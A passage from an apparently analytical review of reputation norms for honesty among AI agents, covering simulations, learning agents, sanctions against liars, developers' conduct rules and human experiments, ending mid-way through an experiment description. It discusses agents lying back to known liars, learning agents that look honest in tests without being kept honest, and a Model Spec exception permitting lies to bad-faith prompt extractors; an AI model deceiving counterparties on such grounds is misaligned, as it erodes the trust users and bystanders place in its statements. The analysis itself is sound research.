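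When 98% of agents are in good standing, two agents in bad standing meet about once in 2,600 encounters, so how a norm judges their dealings rarely matters until bad reputations become common. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, simulated each of the eight norms on random networks, with help worth twice its cost and unconditional defectors entering about once every ten steps. All eight kept cooperation high when information was complete and players changed strategy slowly. When players switched faster, L3 to L6, which include simple standing and stern judging, failed first. The same four needed the most reliable information. In one version, where players learned reputations from neighbours, cooperation under these norms failed when fewer than a quarter of the neighbours knew a player's latest reputation, and was almost complete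 when more than 40% did. L7 and L8 lasted longest.

The likely reason is a loophole in the last column of the table. Under L3 to L6, a habitual liar earns a good name whenever it lies to an agent with a bad name. When few agents have bad names, it seldom gets the chance and has a good name about 3% of the time, but if half of all names are bad, it has a good name half of the time. L1, L2, L7 and L8 close the loophole, but L1 and L2 also require agents with bad names to be honest with one another, so a liar that never reforms can exploit them.

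Glynatsi and colleagues reached a compatible result by algebra, finding that L7 stays stable over the widest range of errors of the eight norms. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, call this norm "staying" because dealings with a bad recipient leave the donor's image unchanged. A bad name then lasts a little longer, so avoiding one is worth more. At a 1% error rate the difference is slight, with a good name worth about 5.05 under staying and 4.95 under stern judging.

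### The pull toward leniency

Simple standing and stern judging keep the same number of agents in good standing and are stable under the same condition. They differ in how well they prevent the spread of agents that are honest with everyone. When those agents spread, liars can invade.

Under simple standing, a speaker that tells a known liar the truth loses 0.99 in payoff, and its reputation is unaffected. About one listener in 51 is in bad standing, so a lenient agent loses an average of 0.02 per turn as speaker compared with a discriminator. Under stern judging, the lenient agent loses the same 0.99 and usually gets a bad reputation as well. Its chance of a good reputation falls from 0.99 to about 0.02, which lowers its payoff by another 4.80. It therefore loses 5.79 each time it tells a known liar the truth, or an average of 0.11 per turn as speaker.

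Both losses depend on the error rate, because the only "liars" in such a population are honest agents that make mistakes. The table uses the same rate for execution errors and assessment errors.

| Rate of each error | In good standing, simple standing or stern judging | In good standing, shunning | Lenient agent's loss, simple standing | Lenient agent's loss, stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
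| 0.1% | 99.8% | 33% | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 98% | 34% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 83% | 36% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The case for enforcement weakens as agents and judges make fewer mistakes. If they made none, lenient agents would do just as well as discriminators under either norm, as they did in the 1998 model.

Now suppose that leniency spreads anyway. Under simple standing, lenient agents keep reputations as good as everyone else's, so their disadvantage stays at 0.02 however many of them there are. Under stern judging, they keep losing their good reputations, which gives the remaining discriminators more agents to sanction. The disadvantage grows to 0.13 when half of the population is lenient and to 0.16 when only 21% still discriminate. Below that share, a lone liar earns the most, as under image scoring. Selection against leniency therefore strengthens under stern judging as the population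 approaches this threshold, but stays equally weak throughout under simple standing.

A force that small can easily lose to chance. As a rule of thumb from population genetics, a relative advantage matters only if it is larger than about one divided by the size of the population. The gap of 0.02 is half a percent of the average payoff, so under simple standing discriminators need a population of roughly 200 or more before selection reliably favors them. Under stern judging about 35 would do. (These are orders of magnitude, and they assume that agents copy one another in proportion to payoffs.)

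In their 2007 study, Ohtsuki and Iwasa added slight private errors, so that agents' opinions differed a little. They found that unconditional and conditional cooperators coexisted stably under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, so leniency does not always lead to collapse.

### Stern judging in competition

Pacheco and colleagues simulated competition between norms. Each of 64 tribes had 64 members and judged them by one of the 256 possible assessment rules. Members inherited one of 16 action rules and met every other member of their tribe once per generation. The more successful action rules spread within the tribe. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The losing tribe's norm then shifted toward the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few of the winners moved into the losing tribe. Both kinds of error occurred at a rate of 0.1%.

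In simulations by Pacheco and colleagues, stern judging emerged whether tribes compared average payoffs, fought wars of attrition or took over one another at random with probability proportional to success. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each value of the benefit and began recording outcomes after 9,000 generations. Stern judging ignores the speaker's own standing, although tribes could have evolved norms that consider it.

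Pacheco and colleagues attribute the success of stern judging to its clarity. In every encounter one move is good and the other is bad, so an agent can always lose or regain a good reputation in one step. Simple standing may also do worse because it is lenient. In tribes of 64 agents with rare errors, random drift is strong, and under simple standing there is little to stop indiscriminate helpers from taking over a tribe.

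In a separate comparison, the team fixed each tribe's norm and let only the action rules evolve. Stern judging did best over a wide range of benefits. Standing and simple standing performed about equally well, and image scoring did far worse. The near tie suggests that a register of agents gains little from recording the speaker's previous standing as well as the listener's.

The tribal result has limits. Norms were copied piece by piece through a mechanism that Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge was artificial, and all members of a tribe agreed on everyone's reputation. Stern judging also has a smaller stable region than staying, another of the eight norms. Its advantage over simple standing is that agents who deviate from it lose more. Glynatsi and colleagues found this when they compared the followers of each norm with all 15 alternative action rules at error rates of 10%, whether helping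 reduced the helper's payoff a little or a lot.

### Can learning agents find these norms?

So far the successful rules have spread by inheritance or imitation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusts to its own rewards instead, and it might never reach a rule that would be stable once established.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Q-learning. Each agent estimates the long-run payoff of each act in each situation. It usually picks the act with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates its estimates from a batch of recent encounters. A discount factor γ sets how much the next round counts compared with the present one. When agents know everyone's reputation, the action rule of each of the leading eight is a stable outcome of learning if γ > c/b. In the running example, the next round has to count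 for more than a fifth as much as the present one. The condition has the same form as q > c/b, with γ in place of q.

Their simulated agents started out refusing everyone and could still learn each of the eight action rules. That is encouraging, because universal refusal is itself stable and learners can get stuck there. But the modellers supplied the verdicts, so the agents learned only how to act under them. In the test of image scoring, the modellers also fixed how agents treated bad recipients, and the agents learned only whether to help good ones. Discriminating was then stable whenever γq > c/b. Image scoring gives the wrong verdict on the choice they fixed, so this result doesn't show that the plain honesty score would work.

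In the same work, agents that began with optimistic estimates kept helping more often than not in one-shot games with no reputations, as long as they acted at random less than 1 − √(c/b) of the time, which is 55% at the stakes of the running example. Refusing would have earned them higher payoffs, but they explored too little to find out. New learning agents can therefore look honest in tests for a while even when no norm keeps them honest.

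*The Reciprocity Gradient* studies a single newcomer that joins a population already following simple standing or stern judging. The newcomer struggles to connect its acts with their rewards, because the reward for helping arrives later, from a different agent, and depends on how someone judged the act. Four established learning methods never learned this connection when the right act depended on the recipient, and settled on treating everyone alike. In the new method, the learner uses only public observations to model how the others act and judge, then computes through that model how a small change in its conduct would alter the treatment it gets later. This learner learned to tell good recipients from bad ones and reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. It also learned to judge others in the population's own terms, without being told which end of the scale meant "good".

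That newcomer could learn from an established norm, but learning to cooperate is harder without one. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes an experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues (2021), who gave Q-learning agents public reputation labels. Cooperation emerged only when they added agents with fixed strategies to the population or gave the learners an extra internal reward. An operator who wants learning agents to hold one another to honesty will probably have to publish reputation labels and supply the first discriminators.

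## Should punishing a known liar count against the punisher?

The first discriminators an operator supplies will meet liars and must respond to them. The running example assumes that the liar loses the full 5 but doesn't specify how the discriminators respond. The choice of response matters a great deal for speech, because one of the obvious sanctions is itself a lie.

### Four sanctions

An agent that meets a known liar can lie back, refuse to deal with or believe the liar, warn others, or spend time and money to harm the liar, for example by filing a complaint that gets the liar fined. The donation game includes only helping and not helping, so most published norms don't explicitly cover the other moves. The table applies the plainest reading of each norm to all four responses.

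| Sanction against a known liar | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie back | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuse to deal | Bad, or no change if only statements count | Good | Good | Bad, or no change if refusing is not an act |
| Warn others truthfully | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Pay to harm | Bad, or no change if only statements count | Good | Good | Bad |

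Whether image scoring penalizes refusal depends on how it is set up. In the 1998 model, a donor lost a point for not helping, but an honesty score that counts only true and false statements does not change when an agent declines to speak.

All four norms judge a warning the same way because it is a true statement to a third agent. If that agent is in good standing, the warner earns a good reputation. Warnings also strengthen every other sanction. Suppose only one agent in ten sees a given lie. At b = 5 and c = 1, the liar gains 1 and expects to lose 0.5 on its next turn as listener, so it still benefits from lying. If the victim's warning reaches 15% of the population, about 23.5% know of the lie and the expected loss rises to almost 1.2, which is more than the liar gains. However, the warning may itself be a lie.

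A listener that disbelieves a known liar is protecting itself, so disbelief doesn't depend on anyone else's judgment. It hardly hurts the liar in the die game, because the listener usually still guesses wrong and the liar gains 0.8 on average instead of 1. With a coin toss, the liar gains nothing because disbelieving one result reveals the other.

### A duty to lie

Image scoring lowers the punisher's reputation because, in the donation game, the punishment and the offence are the same act, refusing to help. Simple standing and stern judging excuse the punisher, which seems mild when the punishment is only withholding a donation from someone with a bad reputation. The same rules seem much odder for speech. If the only alternative to telling the truth is lying, stern judging requires agents to lie to known liars, while simple standing permits it.

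At a 1% error rate, about 2% of listeners are in bad standing under either norm, and discriminators lie to all of them. Another 1% of statements are false by accident. In total, about 2.9% of statements are false, and two thirds of those are deliberate lies that onlookers approve of. At a 10% error rate, a quarter of statements are false, and again two thirds of those are deliberate. The norm keeps most agents honest with one another, but it nearly triples the number of falsehoods that accidents alone would cause.

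Lying back is also a poor sanction when everyone knows the rules and reputations are public, because a known liar then knows that discriminators will lie to it. If the message reports a coin toss, the liar can reverse it and lose nothing, whereas with silence it would have to guess and would lose 2.5 on average. In the die game it can rule out the reported number, which brings its expected loss to 4, slightly less than the 4.17 it would lose from silence. The lie does its full damage only to a liar that still trusts the speaker, such as one that doesn't know it has been found out.

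### Why spare the punisher?

The strongest theoretical argument is that all of the leading eight do, as long as the punisher is itself in good standing.

The cost of condemning punishers can be counted. An agent that slips meets about one sanctioner before it recovers, and if onlookers approve of the sanction with probability s, they create a further bad name with probability 1 − s. The sanctioner then meets a sanctioner of its own, and so on. One slip therefore leads to

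1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s

bad names in all. With s = 0.99 that is hardly more than one. If onlookers condemn half of all justified sanctions, each slip produces two bad names, and the share of agents in bad standing rises from 2% to about 4%. If they condemn nine in ten, it is ten bad names, and about 16% of agents are in bad standing. Condemning punishers even some of the time is expensive, and most of the agents that pay for it never lied to anyone honest.

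Merchants may have arrived at the same idea before theorists did. The economic historian Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that a shared reputation system kept trade honest among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant relied on agents abroad to unload his goods, pay customs, store the cargo, and choose its buyers and price. An agent could easily embezzle, and a merchant who expected that would not have hired him. In Greif's account, the traders formed a coalition whose members hired only one another and agreed never to hire an agent who had cheated any of them.

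Under the coalition's rules, if a known cheat later set up as a merchant, the other members did not consider an agent who cheated him to be a cheat. This is simple standing applied to embezzlement. Members were allowed, though not required, to cheat him, but they had to refuse to hire him.

Individual merchants also had a selfish reason to keep up the boycott. A cheat whom nobody else will hire has no future commissions to lose, so he is the agent most likely to cheat again. The rule about punishers stopped him from escaping the boycott by becoming an employer.

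Economic historians dispute whether the coalition worked like this. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged the evidence for it, and Greif (2008) set out to refute them in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. In a later reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he again traced the agents' honesty to a credible threat of losing future profitable relations. The Maghribi rules are good evidence that such a norm is coherent, but weaker evidence that it ever governed much trade.

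### The trouble with licensed lies

If onlookers excuse lies to liars, then a listener's bad name is worth something to everyone who would like to lie to it. In the running example a speaker saves 0.99 each time it has an accepted excuse. Suppose an agent lies to an honest listener and claims that the listener had it coming, and onlookers accept the story with probability p. The lie now brings a loss of 4.80 only when they reject it, so lying pays whenever

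(1 − p) × 4.80 < 0.99,

or p greater than about 0.79. That looks like a comfortable margin, but as with undetected lies, agents can pick their moments and use only the convincing pretexts.

The count of bad names above was low because nearly all onlookers recognised a justified sanction when they saw one. An onlooker that knows what was said, but not that the listener had lied, sees an unprovoked lie. So s is the share of sanctions that onlookers understand, and where information spreads poorly, even a lenient norm gives results closer to those for image scoring. The sanctioned agent may not understand either. If it misread a file last turn and unknowingly said something false, the lie it gets back looks like a first offence, so it thinks it has good reason to retaliate.

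The donation game also leaves out bystanders. A refused donation affects one recipient, but a false statement can reach anyone who reads the same channel or relies on the same record, and the liar may also pass it on. If an agent posts a wrong delivery date to punish one liar, and ten honest agents also plan around it, with 5 at stake for each agent, the liar loses 5 and the honest agents lose 50 in total.

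Bystanders can also lose their good standing. Suppose an agent acting in good faith picks up a lie told to a liar and repeats it to a listener in good standing. Onlookers see this as a lie like any other, so the agent gets a bad name, and the next discriminator it meets lies to it, which puts another falsehood into circulation. In a rough calculation modelled on the running example, the share of agents in bad standing doubles from 2% to about 4% if agents repeat half of all sanctioning lies once, and reaches roughly 15% if they repeat nine in ten. As the rate approaches one repetition per lie, each bad name produces nearly one more, just as it does under image scoring, even though onlookers approve of every sanction they recognise.

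Punishing known liars by lying to them would be especially risky among agents that summarise documents for one another and pass the summaries along, because the false information could spread to other agents.

### Refusing instead of lying

All of these problems come from punishing lies with lies. A refusal spreads no falsehood, and the liar sees at once that it is being refused. The calculations below extend the running example to refusals and do not come from the literature.

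Take the plain honesty score again, in the version that records only statements. A discriminator tells the truth to listeners in good standing and turns known liars away, and when it turns one away its name stays whatever it was. With g as the share of agents in good standing and k as the chance that an attempt at the truth earns a bad name, the share after one turn is

g′ = g(1 − k) + (1 − g)g.

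Setting g′ equal to g gives g = 1 − k, or about 98%. The score that left a third of agents in good standing when lying was the only sanction now does as well as stern judging. It works without the listener's record because the punisher no longer does anything that resembles the offence.

Unfortunately, the score also doesn't penalize an agent that refuses everyone. Such an agent starts with a good reputation and keeps it because it never makes a statement. It gives up nothing as a speaker, and as a listener it gets the truth from every discriminator it meets, which is worth 4.95 a turn. Discriminators earn 3.88, so refusers spread, leaving fewer agents that tell anybody anything. Eventually every payoff is zero, although no agent has lied and all have good reputations.

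The remedy is to give agents a bad reputation for refusing a listener in good standing, but not for refusing a known liar. An agent that refuses everyone then gets a good reputation only about 3% of the time, and its payoff drops from 4.95 to 0.14. But onlookers must again know who the listener was and what its reputation was at the time, which the plain score was supposed to make unnecessary.

#### When refusing costs the refuser something

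So far honesty has been a favour, which leaves an agent worse off than refusing would. But in most business between agents, both sides want the deal. Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to the speaker and 3 to the listener. If the speaker lies, it gets 2 and the listener loses 2. If it refuses, both get nothing. As in the running example, a lie leaves the speaker 1 better off and the listener 5 worse off than the truth would, and an honest deal produces 4 in total.

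The universal refuser is now harmless because it gives up its own share of every deal. It earns 2.95 per pair of turns, against 3.88 for a discriminator, so nobody needs to punish refusals of this kind.

But punishing a liar now lowers the punisher's payoff. A discriminator that turns away a known liar gives up about 1, while a lenient agent, which deals honestly with everybody, keeps that 1 and, under the plain score or simple standing, its good reputation too. With one listener in 51 in bad standing, the discriminator earns about 0.02 less per pair of turns than the lenient agent, whereas in the original version of the game under simple standing it earned 0.02 more. Even this small difference makes selection favor the lenient agents, and once there are enough of them a liar can lie freely.

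Simple standing also works badly in deals because it approves of whatever an agent does to a known liar. The most profitable option is to take the deal and cheat, so agents would punish liars by lying to them even when they could have walked away.

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, state a general principle. Following the prescribed action must earn a good name, and any deviation that gives the donor a higher immediate payoff must earn a bad one. It doesn't matter how deviations that lower the donor's payoff are judged, since nobody gains by them. If the prescription is to tell the truth to the good and refuse known liars, then refusing a known liar must earn a good name.

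| Act | Speaker's payoff | Listener in good standing | Known liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour: tell the truth | −1 | Good | Either |
| Favour: lie | 0 | Bad | Bad, to break the tie with refusing |
| Favour: refuse | 0 | Bad | Good |
| Deal: tell the truth | 1 | Good | Bad |
| Deal: lie | 2 | Bad | Bad |
| Deal: refuse | 0 | Either | Good |

The norm must therefore penalize unjustified refusals where refusing saves money, and continued business with liars where refusing costs money. In the second case, even an honest deal with a known liar earns an agent a bad name, which resembles the strange verdict of literal stern judging. But the agent can always keep its good name without saying anything false, by refusing the deal.

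The penalty for dealing with liars must also be large enough. An agent in good standing can expect 2.95 from its next turn as listener, while one in bad standing is refused, so following the norm is worth about 2.89. Cheating a known liar brings in only 2, so agents refuse instead. If an honest deal were worth 2 to the speaker and a lie 3, cheating the liar would be worth more than refusing it, and the sanction would break down. Boycotts therefore work best when no single deal is worth more to an agent than its access to the next one.

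Refusing also makes most pretexts unprofitable, at least in deals, because an agent that invents an excuse to turn away an honest partner only loses its own share of the deal.

A boycott can be too thorough, though. In the calculation, only speakers refuse, so an agent with a bad name can still recover by telling the truth to a good listener. If listeners refuse as well, it can't recover. About 2% of agents lose their good name by mistake each turn, so the pool of acceptable partners slowly shrinks. The Maghribi coalition's promise never to hire a cheat again would have had this drawback if the members had often accused honest agents by mistake. Letting agents recover their good name through small deals, where a lie would do little damage, would solve the problem without giving up much deterrence.

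### Paying to harm the liar

In costly punishment, the punisher gives up something to make the offender worse off. It is the harshest of the four sanctions and the only one with a full mathematical treatment. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak gave the donor a third move besides helping and doing nothing: giving up α so that the recipient loses β. Onlookers judge each of six cases (three moves toward two kinds of recipient) as good or bad, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible norms. They checked all nine action rules against each norm, 576 combinations in all.

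Only two action rules could sustain cooperation. Under both, donors help recipients with good reputations. One rule has donors do nothing to recipients with bad reputations, and the other has them give up some of their own payoff to harm them. Defectors can always invade a population that helps everybody, and helping nobody is stable under any norm.

To compare the two, the paper uses a measure it calls social resolution, R = 1 − 2μ, where μ is the chance that the whole population gives an agent the wrong name. R is 1 if onlookers never err and 0 if they might as well toss a coin. Refusing to help the bad is stable if R > c/b. Paying to harm them is stable if

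R > max(c, α)/(b + β).

The argument for costly punishment is that β makes the denominator larger, so punishment can support cooperation even when onlookers are too unreliable for refusal alone to do so.

Whether it leaves anyone better off is another matter. Whenever refusal is stable, it gives the higher average payoff. Costly punishment can win only in the gap where R lies below c/b, and even there it beats a population that never helps anyone only if two more conditions hold:

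R > α/(b + β) and R > (α + β − b + c)/(α + β + b − c).

With b = 2, c = 1, α = ½ and β = 2, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that refusal is best when R is above ½, costly punishment is best when R is between 3/7 and ½, and never helping is best when R is below 3/7. If the harm done by punishment rises to β = 2½, costly punishment is no longer best at any R. A heavier punishment hurts the population more each time onlookers misjudge an innocent agent, which happens often at these error rates.

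By the same formulas, refusal in the running example (b = 5, c = 1) is stable and best as long as onlookers get names wrong less than 40% of the time. If harming a liar lowers the punisher's payoff by ½ and the liar's by 3, costly punishment is best only when the error rate is between 40% and about 44%. If it lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the liar's by 5, as much as a lie would, costly punishment is never best.

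Where punishment and refusal are both stable, punishment yields lower average payoffs, and the gap widens as onlookers err more often. If punishing takes 1 from the punisher and 5 from the target, the average payoff per pair of turns is 3.90 at an error rate of 1%, compared with 3.96 under refusal. At 10%, it is 3.0 compared with 3.6. At 40%, punishment cancels all the population's gains from cooperating.

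Under every norm that sustains costly punishment, an agent that does nothing earns a bad name, even if the recipient deserved it. An agent that walked away from a known liar would therefore count as an offender. This follows from the principle about cheaper deviations, since walking away costs less than punishing. A community that wants its members to fine liars must also condemn members that merely avoid them, so it gives up avoidance, the sanction that does the least collateral damage.

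A population might still get stuck with costly punishment, since a stable norm can persist even when another would give higher payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated two groups, one whose norm sustained refusal and one whose norm sustained costly punishment. Members sometimes compared payoffs across the groups and moved to the better-off one, adopting its norm. The group that refused took over rapidly. Agents that can switch marketplaces would plausibly do the same, though an operator that locks them in would remove this pressure against costly punishment.

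This does not fully settle the question, because the main analysis assumes that everyone agrees on each individual's reputation. In simulations where individuals made their own errors, cooperation needed enough gossip to restore agreement. The model also assumes that a refusal to cooperate has its full effect on the target. A liar that has already made a large gain and plans to leave the population has no future dealings to lose, but a fine can still punish it.

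### What developers' rules leave open

The large developers publish rules for their models' conduct, which can also affect how an agent treats a liar. An agent that follows those rules may be unable to carry out some sanctions, even if the register's norms reward them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Its standard of honesty goes beyond ordinary human morality. According to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, honesty is even more crucial for Claude than for a person, because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable and influential AIs tell them. The components of honesty he lists include being truthful, non-deceptive and non-manipulative.

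That reason applies whoever is listening. If people and other agents are to rely on what Claude says, a lie to a liar damages their trust too, for much the same reason that it harms bystanders in the calculation above. Courtesy, by contrast, is reciprocal. According to *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should be courteous to AI agents it doesn't work for if they are courteous, but it need not follow their instructions and should judge from context how to treat them. The constitution therefore gives Claude plenty of room to turn a bad counterparty away, but no comparable room to deceive one.

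In the October 2025 version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse rather than lie. For instance, if a user asked whether the model's confidential instructions contained a particular word, the model was supposed to decline to answer, and a false "no" counted as a violation. Lying was a last resort, allowed only where strictly necessary to protect information that higher-level instructions had explicitly marked as confidential, or where the user was clearly trying in bad faith to trick the model into revealing its instructions.

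The exception for bad faith resembles simple standing, because a listener's own dishonesty permits the model to tell a lie that would otherwise be forbidden but doesn't require it to. The purpose is different, though, since the lie is meant to protect a secret and not to punish anyone. The exception also covers only one narrow kind of trickery, so it would not allow a model to deceive a trading partner because that partner had once deceived somebody else.

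Under the same version, the model was to assess whether outside parties could be trusted before sending them private information or dealing with them on a user's behalf. If in doubt about sending sensitive information, it was to ask the user or avoid the interaction. Avoiding the interaction amounts to the refusal sanction, though the reason for it is security rather than reciprocity.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old versions philosophically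 and practically similar, although he counts the rule against lying among the parts with changes worth discussing. He also points to a new instruction that the model should not get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action, so an agent forbidden to lie to a liar could not have another agent do it.

Of the four sanctions, these rules mostly forbid lying back and still allow refusal. Whether they allow a warning depends on what it reveals. A model can tell its own user that a counterparty lied, and the value of transparency seems to favor doing so, but under the 2025 rules it could not pass private information to outsiders without authorization. Paying to harm a liar fits badly with the value of minimizing harm, which Newsroom America describes as covering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

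An agent built to such rules won't lie, so it would do badly on a register that applied stern judging literally. If onlookers accept only a lie as the sanction, the agent loses about 5.79 each time it gives a known liar an honest answer. If they accept a refusal, it can keep its good reputation by declining to answer, which its rules allow. An operator whose market mixes agents from several developers therefore has a practical reason to define the sanction as refusal from the start.

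In models of indirect reciprocity, each player bears the losses from its own choices, but an agent that even refuses a profitable deal with a liar passes the loss to its user. In the example above, refusing leaves the user 1 worse off for the sake of honesty among agents the user may never hear about. Mowshowitz describes the 2026 Spec as telling the model to warn people about a bad choice and then let them make it. If the user still wants the deal, an agent that follows this would go ahead and lose standing on any register that penalises dealing with liars. A boycott of liars would therefore last only as long as users, or the developers who deploy the agents, accepted the losses.

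## How do people judge those who punish or deceive a liar?

Users will more readily accept losses from a boycott of liars if it matches their own sense of who has behaved well. Psychologists and economists have studied these judgments since about 2000, mostly with games in which the bad behavior is refusing to help. Fewer experiments involve lying.

### Do people consider who was refused?

When deciding whether to help someone, people consider what that person has done before. In an early test, described in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Wedekind and Milinski put Swiss students into eight groups of ten under pseudonyms. Over six rounds, each donor saw a recipient's earlier choices and could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) count this among the experiments that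 have consistently found people using first-order information, meaning information about a person's past actions.

Evidence on whether people use second-order information is mixed. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested whether people follow image scoring or standing in 23 groups of seven. Some donors saw only what the recipient had done. Others also saw the past conduct of the people the recipient had helped or refused, so they could tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. The extra information made no difference to how donors treated someone who had refused. The results largely fitted image scoring and differed strongly from standing. Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing may demand too much working memory.

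Some players in that experiment refused to help anyone. Donors who refused to help these players were more generous to others afterwards, as one would expect if they thought a justified refusal had damaged their reputation and wanted to repair it.

Tateishi and Imada review later experiments that gave people more reason or more time to look at second-order information. When Ule and colleagues charged a small fee for it, about twice as many of the conditional helpers relied on first-order information alone as used both kinds. Swakman and colleagues found that people did use second-order information when a donor had refused to help, and were kinder to donors who had refused a bad recipient than to those who had refused a good one. If the donor had helped, it mattered little whom, and Okada and colleagues found the same. So people seem to ask about the recipient mainly when the donor has refused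 to help.

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) measured how people judge someone who gives or refuses help, using three online experiments in Japan with 200 new participants each. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and the colleague agrees or refuses. The worker is either hard-working and helpful or often skips shifts for selfish reasons. In the second, a neighbour asks for personal advice. The third is a donation game in which the recipient had donated in all of the last five rounds or in none. Participants rated the donor, meaning the person asked to help, on three five-point scales, giving a total from 3 to 15 with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median ratings implied by the paper's regression estimates.

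| Experiment | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Personal advice | 13 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Donation game | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The median rating of a justified refusal was exactly neutral all three times, and the ratings formed a single peak in the middle. A mixture of image scorers and followers of simple standing could produce the same median, but the ratings would then have formed two peaks, one low and one high.

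Yamamoto and colleagues present this as a departure from theory, which requires onlookers to approve of justified refusals, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. If "neutral" means that the donor keeps its existing reputation, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, as under all of the leading eight norms. Yamamoto's team notes that the pattern matches L1, the standing norm, although they didn't vary the donor's own reputation and so couldn't test the rest of that norm. If "neutral" means "don't know", some onlookers would condemn the refusal when forced to choose, but by the previous section's count, bad reputations stay rare unless most onlookers condemn it.

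Tateishi and Imada repeated the donation-game version with 604 Japanese participants, each of whom rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one. Donors who helped a good recipient scored about 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one, so this time the recipient's reputation mattered in both cases. Tateishi and Imada also sorted people into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When donors helped, the recipient's reputation affected the rating by about 6 points more if everyone involved belonged to the rater's own group. When donors refused, group membership made no difference.

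The same participants also said whether they would donate to each donor themselves. Unexpectedly, they were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, with odds about three times as high. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but suggest that a recipient who had donated five times out of five may have seemed excessively generous, a trait that Japanese participants in earlier work disliked. The question was hypothetical, but the result is a reason not to read too much into ratings, because in the theory a liar is deterred by how others treat it, whatever they think of it.

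### Do third parties pay to punish lies?

None of the bad recipients discussed so far was a liar. *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment* (Ohtsubo, Masuda and colleagues, 2010) used a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who then decides how much of the total to return. The second player first asked for the money and promised to return a certain amount. A third participant, who had no stake in the outcome, watched and could pay to reduce the second player's earnings.

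In the first experiment, the player promised to return half of the total but returned less. Participants paid more to punish this than to punish an equally lopsided split without a promise. The promise might only have made the unfairness seem worse, so in the second experiment the player promised more than half and returned exactly half. Although this split was fair, 16 of 30 participants punished the player who broke the promise, compared with one of 30 when the player returned half without having promised more.

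Thirty people is a small sample, but a difference of 16 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. A broken promise also differs somewhat from the lie in the running example, because the player may have meant the promise when making it.

A more general objection is that people who seem to punish on principle may just envy a player who ended up richer than they did. When other researchers controlled for such problems, participants stopped punishing unfair players. Konishi and Ohtsubo (2015) therefore tested dishonesty again with a stricter design in *Does dishonesty really invite third-party punishment?*, and participants still punished dishonest players. In a separate article, Ohtsubo and Konishi (2015) acknowledged that refined methods had cast serious doubt on third-party punishment in general. Lying may be one of the few offences for which the evidence of such punishment holds up.

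#### Bigger lies, harsher punishment

People treat some lies differently from others, unlike the norms in the donation game, which treat every lie alike. *Nudging enforcers* (Dimant and Gesche, 2023) showed this with a sample of 1,240 people, representative of working-age Americans, who could punish players for lying about a die roll. Each liar had a partner, and one of the two would win a $2.50 bonus by lottery. The partner always held three tickets, while the liar held as many as the number he or she reported, from one to five. For each possible lie, punishers could take up to $1.50 from the liar at no cost to themselves.

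Punishers imposed about 45% of the maximum punishment for overstating the roll by one, and about ten percentage points more for each further step. For lies of the same size, they imposed 44% of the maximum when the lie evened out the chances and 53% when it made them unequal. For example, somebody who rolls a 1 and reports a 3 ends up level with the partner, while somebody who rolls a 3 and reports a 5 gets ahead.

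Liars who learned about the punishment could revise their reports, and they lowered them by 0.44 on average. The revised reports were still 0.46 above the true rolls.

Dimant and Gesche also gave 225 people a workplace version, in which they imagined seeing a coworker take a bribe and decided how much evidence to hand over. On average, they handed over enough evidence for a 78% chance of punishment when the bribe put the coworker ahead of them, and 62% when it made up for a bonus that only the coworker had missed.

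People punished somewhat more after reading that most others had reported truthfully, or that most others thought one should. In a further survey of 1,519 people, such messages changed opinion about what is acceptable mainly where opinion was divided. Without a message, people disagreed about the lie that evened out the chances but mostly condemned the lie that created an advantage, and the message had little effect on opinion of that second lie. An operator's published rules would probably have the most influence where people have no settled view, which seems to include how to treat a known liar.

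### Lying back

People do lie in revenge. In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, 560 students played in pairs. The first player received 10 tokens and could send some or all of them to the second, who got triple the amount. The second player then saw a die roll and reported a number to the first. If the first player guessed the true number, both received 10 tokens. If not, the second player received 12 and the first only 4. The second player decided what to report for each amount the first player might have sent, before learning the actual amount.

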